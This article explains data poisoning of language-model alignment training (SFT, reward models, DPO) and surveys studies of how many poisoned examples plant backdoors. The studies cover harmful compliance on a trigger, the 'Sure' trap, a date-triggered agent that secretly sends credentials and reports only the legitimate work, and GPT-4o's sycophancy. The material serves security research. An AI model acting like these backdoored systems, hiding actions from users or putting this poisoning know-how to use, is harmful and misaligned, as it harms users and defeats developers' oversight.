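# Data Poisoning of LLM Alignment: How Much Poisoned Data Shifts Behaviour While General Capability Stays Intact

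## What does it mean to poison alignment data?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need to modify the finished model, because the developer unknowingly trains it on the poisoned data.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learn to predict text from a vast sample of the web. This stage, called pretraining, leaves a model able to continue a document but poor at following a request. Developers then align the model by training it on example answers, and on human judgements of which answer is better, until it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Some of that data comes from people the developer cannot vet. Poisoning is a more serious threat if an attacker needs to control only a little of the data, and if the altered model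 still looks normal in developers' usual tests.

Data poisoning predates language models. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov described poisoning attacks on support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, in 2012. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, trace the poisoning of deep-learning models to 2017, when Gu and colleagues digitally added stickers to stop signs in training images so that a network would misread stop signs with stickers. Later attacks on text classifiers used an inserted word or a few characters instead of a sticker, and still aimed only to produce a wrong label from a short list. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked models that follow written instructions and found that poisoning a few training tasks also affected tasks whose data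 they had left alone. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, poisoned the human judgements that teach a model to be harmless.

### How alignment training uses its data

The best-known account of the sequence is by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote the answers, and the SFT set held about 13,000 prompts. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the answer in the data set, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that answer. Training minimises

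$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the data set. The loss is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to the listed answer, and it grows as that probability falls. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is good, so whoever writes $y$ determines what the model is trained to say.

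People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, so the next stage uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, with one marked as better. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Because honest labelers often disagree, a dishonest label is somewhat harder to spot.

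A reward model is a second network that learns from these pairs to give any answer a score, $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a person prefers the winning answer $y_w$ to the losing answer $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

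Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

Exchange the labels of a pair and the same loss pushes the two scores in the opposite direction.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

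$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model produced by SFT. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at this stage, so a dishonest judgement can reach the language model only through the reward model's scores.

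Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss. Write $\rho(x,y)$ for the factor by which training has multiplied an answer's probability, that is, its probability under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The loss is then

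$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho(x,y_w)}{\rho(x,y_l)}\right)\right].$$

An answer now has a high implicit reward if training has made it more likely than it was in the reference model.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the answer marked as better and lowers that of the other. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the update is larger the more the model's current ranking of the pair disagrees with its label. In theory, this helps a poisoner. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. Suppose the honest pairs then teach the model to separate good answers from bad by an implicit reward margin of 2. An honest pair now has a weight of 0.12, and a pair with swapped labels has a weight of 0.88, about seven times as much. The reward-model loss has the same form, so it also gives mislabeled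 pairs more weight.

The training stages give an attacker different degrees of control. In SFT, the model is trained to reproduce the attacker's text. In DPO, a poisoned preference pair affects the language model directly. When a reward model is used, the poisoned data must first change its scores, and those scores must then change the language model's answers. Rando and Tramèr note that the attacker can neither write nor label the answers the model produces during reinforcement learning.

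*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets aside group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores the model's outputs using a rule that a computer can check. This training uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt, provided one trusted party runs it. But it is only part of what developers do. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes SFT on answers from humans or existing models, then reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

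### Triggers, backdoors and untriggered shifts

Researchers use "poisoning" to mean different things. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies examples and the victim trains the model, from model poisoning, in which the attacker also controls the training and hands over a finished model. The attacker is in a weaker position in data poisoning because the victim chooses how to train the model.

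A trigger is a feature of the input that activates a planted behaviour. It can be a phrase or a string of characters, but Fendley and colleagues also describe triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or a date. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests unless they contain a secret phrase. An untriggered shift is a change in behaviour that needs no specific trigger, such as a political slant across all of a model's answers. Some attacks fall between the two. In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made models more likely to obey instructions hidden in documents. The general layout of such an attack is enough to exploit this weakness, with no fixed string required.

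Why bother with a trigger at all? Concealment is the obvious reason, and the reward-model loss supplies another. Take a set of prompts on which every honest annotator prefers a refusal to a harmful answer, and let an attacker exchange the labels on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. If the reward model cannot tell the altered pairs from the rest, its loss is lowest when the refusal leads by

$$r(x,\text{refusal}) - r(x,\text{harmful}) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

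At $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the lead is about 2.9 points, and the reward model still predicts the refusal as the winner 95% of the time. The attacker has weakened the preference, but reversing it would take more than half of the pairs. If the attacker also puts a trigger into the altered prompts, the reward model can distinguish them from the unaltered ones. Nearly every label on prompts with the trigger is then the attacker's, even if the altered pairs are a tiny share of the whole data set.

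This calculation is idealised. In real models, training on each slice of the data also affects behaviour on the others, so a backdoor has to overcome what the model learns from honest data about similar prompts. The same reasoning also applies to subjects that honest data hardly covers, where an attacker may supply most of the examples without using a trigger.

### Exchanging labels and adding examples

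An attacker can poison preference data by reversing which answer counts as better, leaving the prompts and answers unchanged, or by injecting pairs with new text. *Unique Security and Privacy Threats of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an attack of the first type, in which Wang and colleagues altered only the labels and got a model to give longer answers to instructions containing a trigger. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injects new pairs, each of which contrasts an answer expressing the attacker's chosen sentiment towards some entity with an answer expressing the opposite sentiment.

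Injection gives the attacker more control, because an attacker who only swaps labels is limited to the answers already in the data set. Injecting a pair also enlarges the data set and leaves the honest data intact, whereas swapping a label replaces an honest comparison with a dishonest one and keeps the set the same size.

Many experiments mix the two. Rando and Tramèr added a trigger to the end of the prompt in existing pairs and reversed the labels, which imitates an annotator who writes a prompt and then judges the answers falsely. Sanderson and colleagues use the term "label-flipping" for all their attacks, including the one on SFT data, where there is no pair to reverse. That attack replaced a refusal with a harmful answer, so it also added new text to the data. A third possibility, deleting examples, has had little study, as Fendley and colleagues point out. They also observe that developers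 who filter their data for harmful content do much the same thing.

### Routes into the data

Public data sets are the most open route for poisoning. Wan and colleagues note that Google's FLAN-PaLM combined more than a thousand open data sets, and that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit. Shao and colleagues note that an attacker could publish a poisoned data set on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, and wait for someone to use it. Wan and colleagues assume an attacker who places 50 to 500 examples in a much larger pool and has no access to the victim model's weights.

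Hired annotators have more influence per person. If InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had worked equal amounts, each would have supplied about 2.5% of the labels. OpenAI screened them and worked closely with them, but the screening tested labelling skill, and a patient attacker can label well enough to pass. In the Anthropic data set that Rando and Tramèr used, the same annotator chose the prompt and ranked the two answers, a combination that their kind of backdoor attack needs. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people. It is unclear how easily an attacker could get hired. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, say that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who gather fine-tuning data, but concede that this route has been studied less than tampering with the public web.

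Ordinary users are the largest group, and each has the least control. Ouyang and colleagues trained on prompts from users but capped them at 200 per user ID, or 0.6% of the prompts in the PPO stage, and the contractors wrote the example answers. The cap applies to each account, and one person can open several. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who chooses prompts and votes on answers, while the model writes every answer. Even that attacker could plant false factual claims using hundreds of votes.

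User votes can shift a deployed model's behaviour even when nobody is attacking it, as an episode at OpenAI shows. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal and that the votes probably amplified the shift. Offline evaluations had generally looked good before launch, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. The votes came from a great many people, so the episode can't be used to estimate how much a single account could shift the model.

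### What the attacker wants, and what "stealthy" means

Shao and colleagues state the attacker's aims in a form that suits most of this literature. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the alignment procedure, $f$ the model before alignment, $D$ the clean data and $D'$ the poison. The developer could have obtained either of two models:

$$f_c = \mathcal{A}(f, D), \qquad f_p = \mathcal{A}(f, D \cup D').$$

Here $f_c$ is the clean-trained control and $f_p$ the poisoned model. (If the attacker alters examples in place, the altered ones replace their originals in $D$.) Write $B$ for the rate of the attacker's chosen behaviour, on inputs with the trigger if there is one, and $C$ for a score on general capability tests. The attacker wants

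$$B(f_p) \gg B(f_c) \quad \text{(effectiveness)}, \qquad C(f_p) \approx C(f_c) \quad \text{(stealthiness)}.$$

Both conditions compare $f_p$ with $f_c$ rather than with the original model $f$, because clean alignment training also changes a model. Ouyang and colleagues saw scores on several public benchmarks fall after reinforcement learning without any poisoning, and mixed some pretraining back in to limit the losses. A before-and-after comparison attributes such losses to the poison, and an ordinary gain from training can hide a loss that the poison caused. Hillel and colleagues report 63.2% on TinyMMLU, a short version of a general-knowledge test, before poisoned training and 62.9% after it. This 0.3-point drop combines the effect of the poison with the effect of the honest feedback in the same run.

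Shao and colleagues define stealth by benchmark scores. Others use the word for different properties, and Fendley and colleagues found it applied even to attacks that merely need little data. Three of these meanings should have separate names.

Benchmark stealth, the property in the formula, means that the poisoned model scores about as well as its clean-trained control on general tests. Behavioural stealth means that the model acts normally whenever the trigger or the targeted task is absent. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on chosen tasks, "stealthy" means that the poisoned models behave normally on tasks the attacker did not target. Sanderson and colleagues instead check whether the quality of answers to prompts without the trigger shifts relative to a clean baseline. Data stealth is a property of the examples rather than the model, and means that a reviewer who reads a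 poisoned example sees nothing wrong with it.

An attack can have one kind of stealth and lack another. Shao and colleagues concede that one of their poisoned samples might look suspicious on its own, and rely on the size of the data set to hide it. An untriggered shift has no behavioural stealth, since anyone who uses the model encounters it, but it may leave every benchmark score unchanged. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a shift of this type. *PoisonBench* (2024) also distinguishes stealthiness from what it calls locality, which is whether the rest of an answer stays good when the trigger is present. A backdoor that ruins the whole answer fails on locality even if it has no effect without the trigger.

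Wan and colleagues compare "dirty-label" poison, which pairs an input with a wrong output, with "clean-label" poison, in which every output is correct and the attacker chooses only the inputs. Clean-label examples would survive a careful human check and even a complete relabelling, but they are weaker. Fendley and colleagues cite an attack by Zeng and colleagues that reached 90% success with dirty labels on 0.145% of the data but needed 1.5%, about ten times as much, with clean labels.

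### Measuring the effect

Three rates recur in studies of backdoors. Let $\mathcal{T}(x)$ be a prompt $x$ with the trigger in it, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}(x)$ the same prompt with something that only resembles the trigger, and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of answers that show the planted behaviour. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[f_p(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big],$$
$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_p(x) \notin \mathcal{B}\big],$$
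$$\text{near-trigger accuracy} = \Pr\big[f_p(\tilde{\mathcal{T}}(x)) \notin \mathcal{B}\big].$$

Attack success rate is the fraction of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the fraction of prompts without the trigger on which it behaves normally. Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, the fraction of prompts with a similar but incorrect trigger on which the model behaves normally, which measures how precisely it has learned the trigger. A backdoor with a success rate of 95%, a clean accuracy of 99% and a near-trigger accuracy of 40% would work and ordinary testing would miss it, but it would also activate on most near misses, so a user could set it off by accident. An attacker wants all three numbers to be close to 100%.

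An attack success rate means little without the same rate for a control model trained on clean data, because some behaviours occur without poisoning. If a model complies with 15% of harmful requests before poisoning and 20% after, its attack success rate is 20%, but the poison accounts for only a quarter of that. The control matters less for behaviours that clean models rarely show. *PoisonForge*, for example, plants mentions of a chosen entity, which its models mentioned in 0% of answers on untargeted tasks before fine-tuning. The control matters more for sycophancy, bias or willingness to help with borderline requests. The success rate also depends on who or what judges the answers, so two studies of the same behaviour may count different answers as successes. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves, while Souly and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort compliance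 from refusal.

Clean accuracy also means different things for different kinds of model. For a reward model, it is the share of trigger-free pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the human annotator. An unpoisoned reward model in Rando and Tramèr's experiments scored only 73%, so a poisoned one that scores 73% has lost no clean accuracy. Clean accuracy never measures general ability, since a model can avoid the planted behaviour on every clean prompt and still have become worse at arithmetic.

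### Counting the dose

Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. Researchers who divide by the clean examples call this a dose of 10%. Researchers who divide by the final set of 1,100 call it 9.1%. For $m$ poisoned and $N$ clean examples, the two conventions are

$$\frac{m}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{m}{N+m}.$$

The two rules give closer results as the share of poisoned data falls. The same 100 examples added to 100,000 clean ones are about 0.1% by either rule. If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, the total does not change, so the percentage is unambiguous.

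The choice of denominator creates a larger discrepancy. Sanderson and colleagues describe poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in their SFT data, or 90 of 4,500. The whole SFT set held 24,500 examples, so those 90 made up 0.37% of it. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares the 2% with another study's share of a whole data set will be off by a factor of more than five.

| Study | Dose as reported | Denominator | Poisoned count | Share of the whole set |
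|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonForge* | 1% | training set | 10 | 1% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 2% | refusal examples only | 90 | 0.37% |
| Shao and colleagues | 10% | 1,000 clean samples | 100 | 9.1% |
| Hillel and colleagues | 10% | ordinary examples, or all 2,000 | about 180 or 200 | 9.1% or 10% |
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% | harmlessness preference pairs | 212 | 0.5% |

The number of poisoned examples and their share of the data can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% is half the share in *PoisonForge* but more than twenty times the count. The count is the better guide to the effort required of an attacker who must write the examples or cast the votes, while the share determines how likely a developer is to find any poison in a random sample of the data. In extreme cases, the share stops being informative. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments,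 250 documents were enough whether they made up 0.0035% of the training text, as for the smallest model, or 0.00016%, as for the largest.

Neither number measures how often the model sees each example. Wan and colleagues trained for ten passes over the data, Shao and colleagues for three, and Souly and colleagues, in fine-tuning, for one, so 100 poisoned examples meant 1,000, 300 and 100 exposures respectively. Counting poisoned pairs can also overstate the attacker's effort. When annotators rank nine answers at once, one dishonest ranking yields 36 poisoned pairs.

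Many poisoning papers don't test how much of the data an attacker must poison. Fendley and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found that 28 (43%) did. They recommend the share of the whole training set as the standard measure of this dose. The other papers may still state the dose they used, which the review recorded separately, but one successful dose shows only that this amount was enough. Finding the smallest dose that works takes a series of training runs that vary only the amount of poison.

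## How many poisoned examples does supervised fine-tuning take?

Adding poison to a fixed set of clean data raises both the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data, so researchers also have to vary the amount of clean data to learn which one determines whether an attack works. If success depends on the share, a developer who collects ten times as much clean data forces an attacker to supply ten times as many poisoned examples. If it depends on the number, the extra clean data gives no protection, and collecting it may bring in more contributors whom the developer cannot vet.

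The first results for instruction-following models could reflect either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, because the amount of clean data never changed. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on ten data sets of about 500 examples each, covering sentiment and toxic language. They put the name of a fictional character into negative texts, labelled the texts positive, and spread them over five of the data sets. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the data, a version with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the name as positive, across thirteen tasks it had not trained on. Clean-label poison, in which the texts are labelled correctly, reached 55.6% with 100 examples and 77.6% with 400.

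In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to ruin the model's answers on any task whenever the trigger appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and changed only how many training tasks contained them. With all the poison in two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for a model without poison. With the poison spread over 36 tasks, the drop was 43 to 46 points. The effect depended on how varied the poisoned examples were, so neither their number nor their share of the training data is enough to predict it.

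### Pretraining: 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples separately from the total amount of data. Their largest experiment concerns pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but it covers the widest range of data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, for eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds per count, which made 72 models in all.

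The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is higher for random tokens than for fluent text. They compared the models' output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts, and considered the backdoor to be working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

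With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in each model, after similar numbers of poisoned documents, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

The experiment tested only three doses, so it can only place each model's threshold between 100 and 250 documents. The threshold could therefore differ between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without the experiment detecting it. If the threshold were a fixed share of the training data, it would have to grow more than twentyfold, which the results rule out.

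In an experiment that needed less compute, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They took Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model with public intermediate checkpoints, and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

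When a higher proportion of each batch was poisoned, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total. A model updates its weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suggest that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Another of their tests fits this idea. When every example in a batch of 1,024 was poisoned, Pythia learned a strong backdoor in only four updates, which took about 4,000 poisoned examples. This held whether it had previously seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of clean data.

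### Fine-tuning: tens of examples, not a percentage

For supervised fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The trigger was meant to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The training set contained harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers; an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals; and harmless instructions. They trained Llama for one pass over the data and took the median of five runs at each dose.

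The attack success rate on Llama rose with the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%.

Each poisoned example came with one refusal, so the number of refusals grew in proportion to the number of poisoned examples. Only the harmless instructions grew a hundredfold, and they contained neither harmful requests nor the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that a large amount of *unrelated* clean data does not dilute a backdoor, but it did not test whether adding many more refusals would.

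GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues could not explain the difference because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains the model. They also trained the language-switching backdoor into GPT-3.5-turbo, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest set because cost limited most poisoning levels to a single run.

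To summarise the dependence on data, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a simple formula that fits the measurements. For Llama, with $m$ poisoned examples in a set of $n$, it produced

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

The exponent shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, so the success rate climbs towards a ceiling of 86%. Solving for the number of poisoned examples that gives a success rate $s$ yields

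$$m = \frac{\ln \ln n - \ln \ln (0.86/s)}{\ln (1/0.86)}.$$

The required $m$ depends on the size of the data set only through the logarithm of its logarithm, so it grows extremely slowly as the data set grows. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the required $m$ by about 3.4, whatever the target $s$.

The formula's shape is more trustworthy than its coefficients. Souly and colleagues found a similar formula for GPT-3.5-turbo and the language switch, $(2/n)^{0.9^{m}}$. As printed, it crosses 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, while the runs crossed it at 50 to 90. The researchers caution that the search can produce a different equation if the range of data is slightly different or the list of permitted mathematical operations changes.

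The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 training examples, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate Souly and colleagues tried, and 90 at the lowest, which was one sixteenth of the highest. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower rates.

Poison worked best when spread evenly through the training set. When placed at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if it declined to zero, as it does in many training schedules. Poison placed at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed wore away its effect.

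The order of the training data can matter as well as the number of poisoned examples. When all the poison came last, Llama needed fewer poisoned examples after 1,000 other examples than after 10,000, so clean data seen before the poison can apparently make the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues also found that 20 poisoned examples could leave a backdoor when they came first but not when they came last, and they have no good explanation for this. If the data set is shuffled, an attacker's examples would not all come first or all come last.

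### From a one-word answer to a hidden tool call

A small, fixed number of poisoned examples was also enough in a different attack. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a one-word trigger to harmful requests and paired each with the one-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers. They fine-tuned Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters for one pass on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 5 to 250 were poisoned. For each poisoned example, they also included one without the trigger that was answered with a refusal.

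The share of triggered requests that the models answered with "Sure" rose to nearly 100% as the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50. The models then often continued with harmful content, which the fine-tuning had not taught them to produce. On harmful requests that the original model had refused, the attack success rate for the 1-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 80% with the trigger and stayed below 15% without it. Neither data set size nor model size made much difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

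The threshold depended on the prompts in the training data. When Tan and colleagues removed every harmful request from the data and attached the trigger to harmless prompts, the models needed about 150 poisoned examples to reliably answer "Sure". The attack success rate of the smaller Llama model then reached only about 20%, compared with 5% without the trigger.

An experiment on software agents needed far more poisoned data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. When the system date fell in a chosen year, the model was to issue the correct command and a second one that sent the user's credentials to an attacker, then mention only the legitimate work in its reply to the user. The attacker in their scenario publishes the finished model and so controls all the training, but the researchers installed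 the backdoor with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

One experiment used 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. A run counted as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the training data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples.

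Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and that adding clean data therefore gives no protection. Their runs support the first claim better than the second. A high share clearly does not make up for a low count, but the sweep contains no runs with a high count and a low share. Even with the largest clean set, 750 poisoned examples made up 19% of the total. It is therefore unknown whether 1,000 poisoned examples would install this behaviour in a data set of 100,000.

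Success also rose with the poisoned share over most of the range. Two of the 47 runs with less than 25% poison succeeded, as did 40 of the 90 between 25% and 55% and 21 of the 24 above 55%. Pallakonda and colleagues point to a dip in the middle, from 22 of 48 runs at 25–35% to 6 of 17 at 35–45%, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Souly and colleagues, who varied the amount of clean data a hundredfold, provide much stronger evidence that the share doesn't matter.

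The sweep shows more clearly how much the outcome depends on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed. Their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%, although their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another. A developer could not tell from the training loss whether the backdoor had worked. An attacker with only one attempt could not be sure of success either. A "threshold" near this dose is a range over which the odds of success improve.

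Clean data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. Among successful runs with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 issued the malicious command on 2% or fewer of the prompts without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 did when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. With the smallest clean set, the median model issued the command on 94% of prompts without the trigger.

### Why more clean data may fail to dilute the poison

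A likely explanation is that clean data rarely contains the trigger, so little of it corrects the association between the trigger and the planted behaviour. The results suggest this explanation but do not establish it.

A formula from Wan and colleagues makes the idea concrete. They used it to choose effective poisoned examples, but it also shows why clean examples might not interfere. Take a simple classifier that counts how often each phrase occurs in a text, multiplies each count $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, and converts the sum into a probability that the text is positive. For a text labelled positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

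$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{\,w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\cdots}},$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times that the trigger occurs. If it does not occur, the gradient is zero. A million clean examples without the trigger would leave its weight exactly where it was.

Each poisoned example does move the weight. Suppose training uses batches of $b$ examples, a learning rate $\eta$ and $E$ passes over the data. With $m$ poisoned examples, the total movement is roughly

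$$\Delta w_T \approx \frac{\eta\, E\, m}{b}\,\bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the average size of the gradient on a poisoned example. The size of the data set does not appear. Doubling the clean data doubles the number of updates, but the additional ones do not touch the trigger's weight.

As this sketch predicts, a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data weakens the poison. Wan and colleagues cut the success of their attack from 92.8% to 21.4% by stopping after two passes instead of ten, and to 29.9% by using a tenth of the learning rate. Ordinary accuracy fell by 4.5 and 8.0 points respectively. But the sketch also implies that a learning rate one sixteenth as high should require 16 times as much poison, and the increase for GPT-3.5-turbo was only 4.5 times. Real networks do not keep a separate weight for each phrase, and common training algorithms rescale their updates.

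If the explanation is right, a trigger made of ordinary words should be harder to plant, because clean examples would also contain it and teach the model to respond normally. The available tests found little sign of this. Wan and colleagues succeeded with the name of a popular phone and with a phrase that insults an actor. For the phrase, about 100 examples taught the model to treat an insult as a sign of approval. Tan and colleagues found about the same attack success rates for a common verb, a rare noun and a rare Chinese character.

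These results are weaker evidence against the explanation than they appear. A phrase that is common in English may never occur in 5,000 training examples. Tan and colleagues placed their verb alone at the end of a prompt, where it seldom appears in clean prompts, so the model could have learned the position as well as the word. They also found that with fewer than 100 poisoned examples, models trained on the common verb were more erratic in how often they said "Sure" without the trigger, as one would expect if they were still learning to tell the trigger from ordinary uses of the word. None of these experiments varied how many clean examples contain the exact trigger with a normal answer, which would be a sharper test.

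A mathematical model supports the general logic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, analysed a simplified regression problem in which each training example carries information about only one of many features. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share and $\tau$ a cap on how extreme a data value can be. If each feature has only a few clean examples, they cannot outweigh a poisoned one, and the error on an affected feature is about $\tau^2$. The share determines only how many features the poison reaches, so the total damage grows as

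$$\varepsilon\tau^2.$$

If each feature has a great many clean examples, they dilute the poison's pull to $\varepsilon\tau$, and the damage grows as

$$(\varepsilon\tau)^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\tau = 10$, the first expression is 0.1 and the second is 0.0001. A rare trigger resembles a feature with few clean examples, because hardly any of the large amount of clean data is relevant to the trigger. This is only an analogy, since the model contains no trigger and Halder and colleagues did not measure attack success.

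### Why the thresholds differ

In the fine-tuning studies, the number of poisoned examples needed to shift a model's behaviour ranges from about 50 to about 1,000.

| Study | Model | Planted behaviour | Passes over the data | Level of success | Poisoned count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | T5, 3 billion parameters | Label negative texts as positive | 10 | 92.8% | 100 |
| Souly and colleagues | GPT-3.5-turbo | Answer in German | 1 | Over 80% | 50–90 |
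| Tan and colleagues | Llama, 1 and 8 billion parameters | Answer "Sure" to harmful requests | 1 | Nearly 100% | About 50 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Add a hidden command | 2 | At least 90% | At least 750, usually 1,000 or more |

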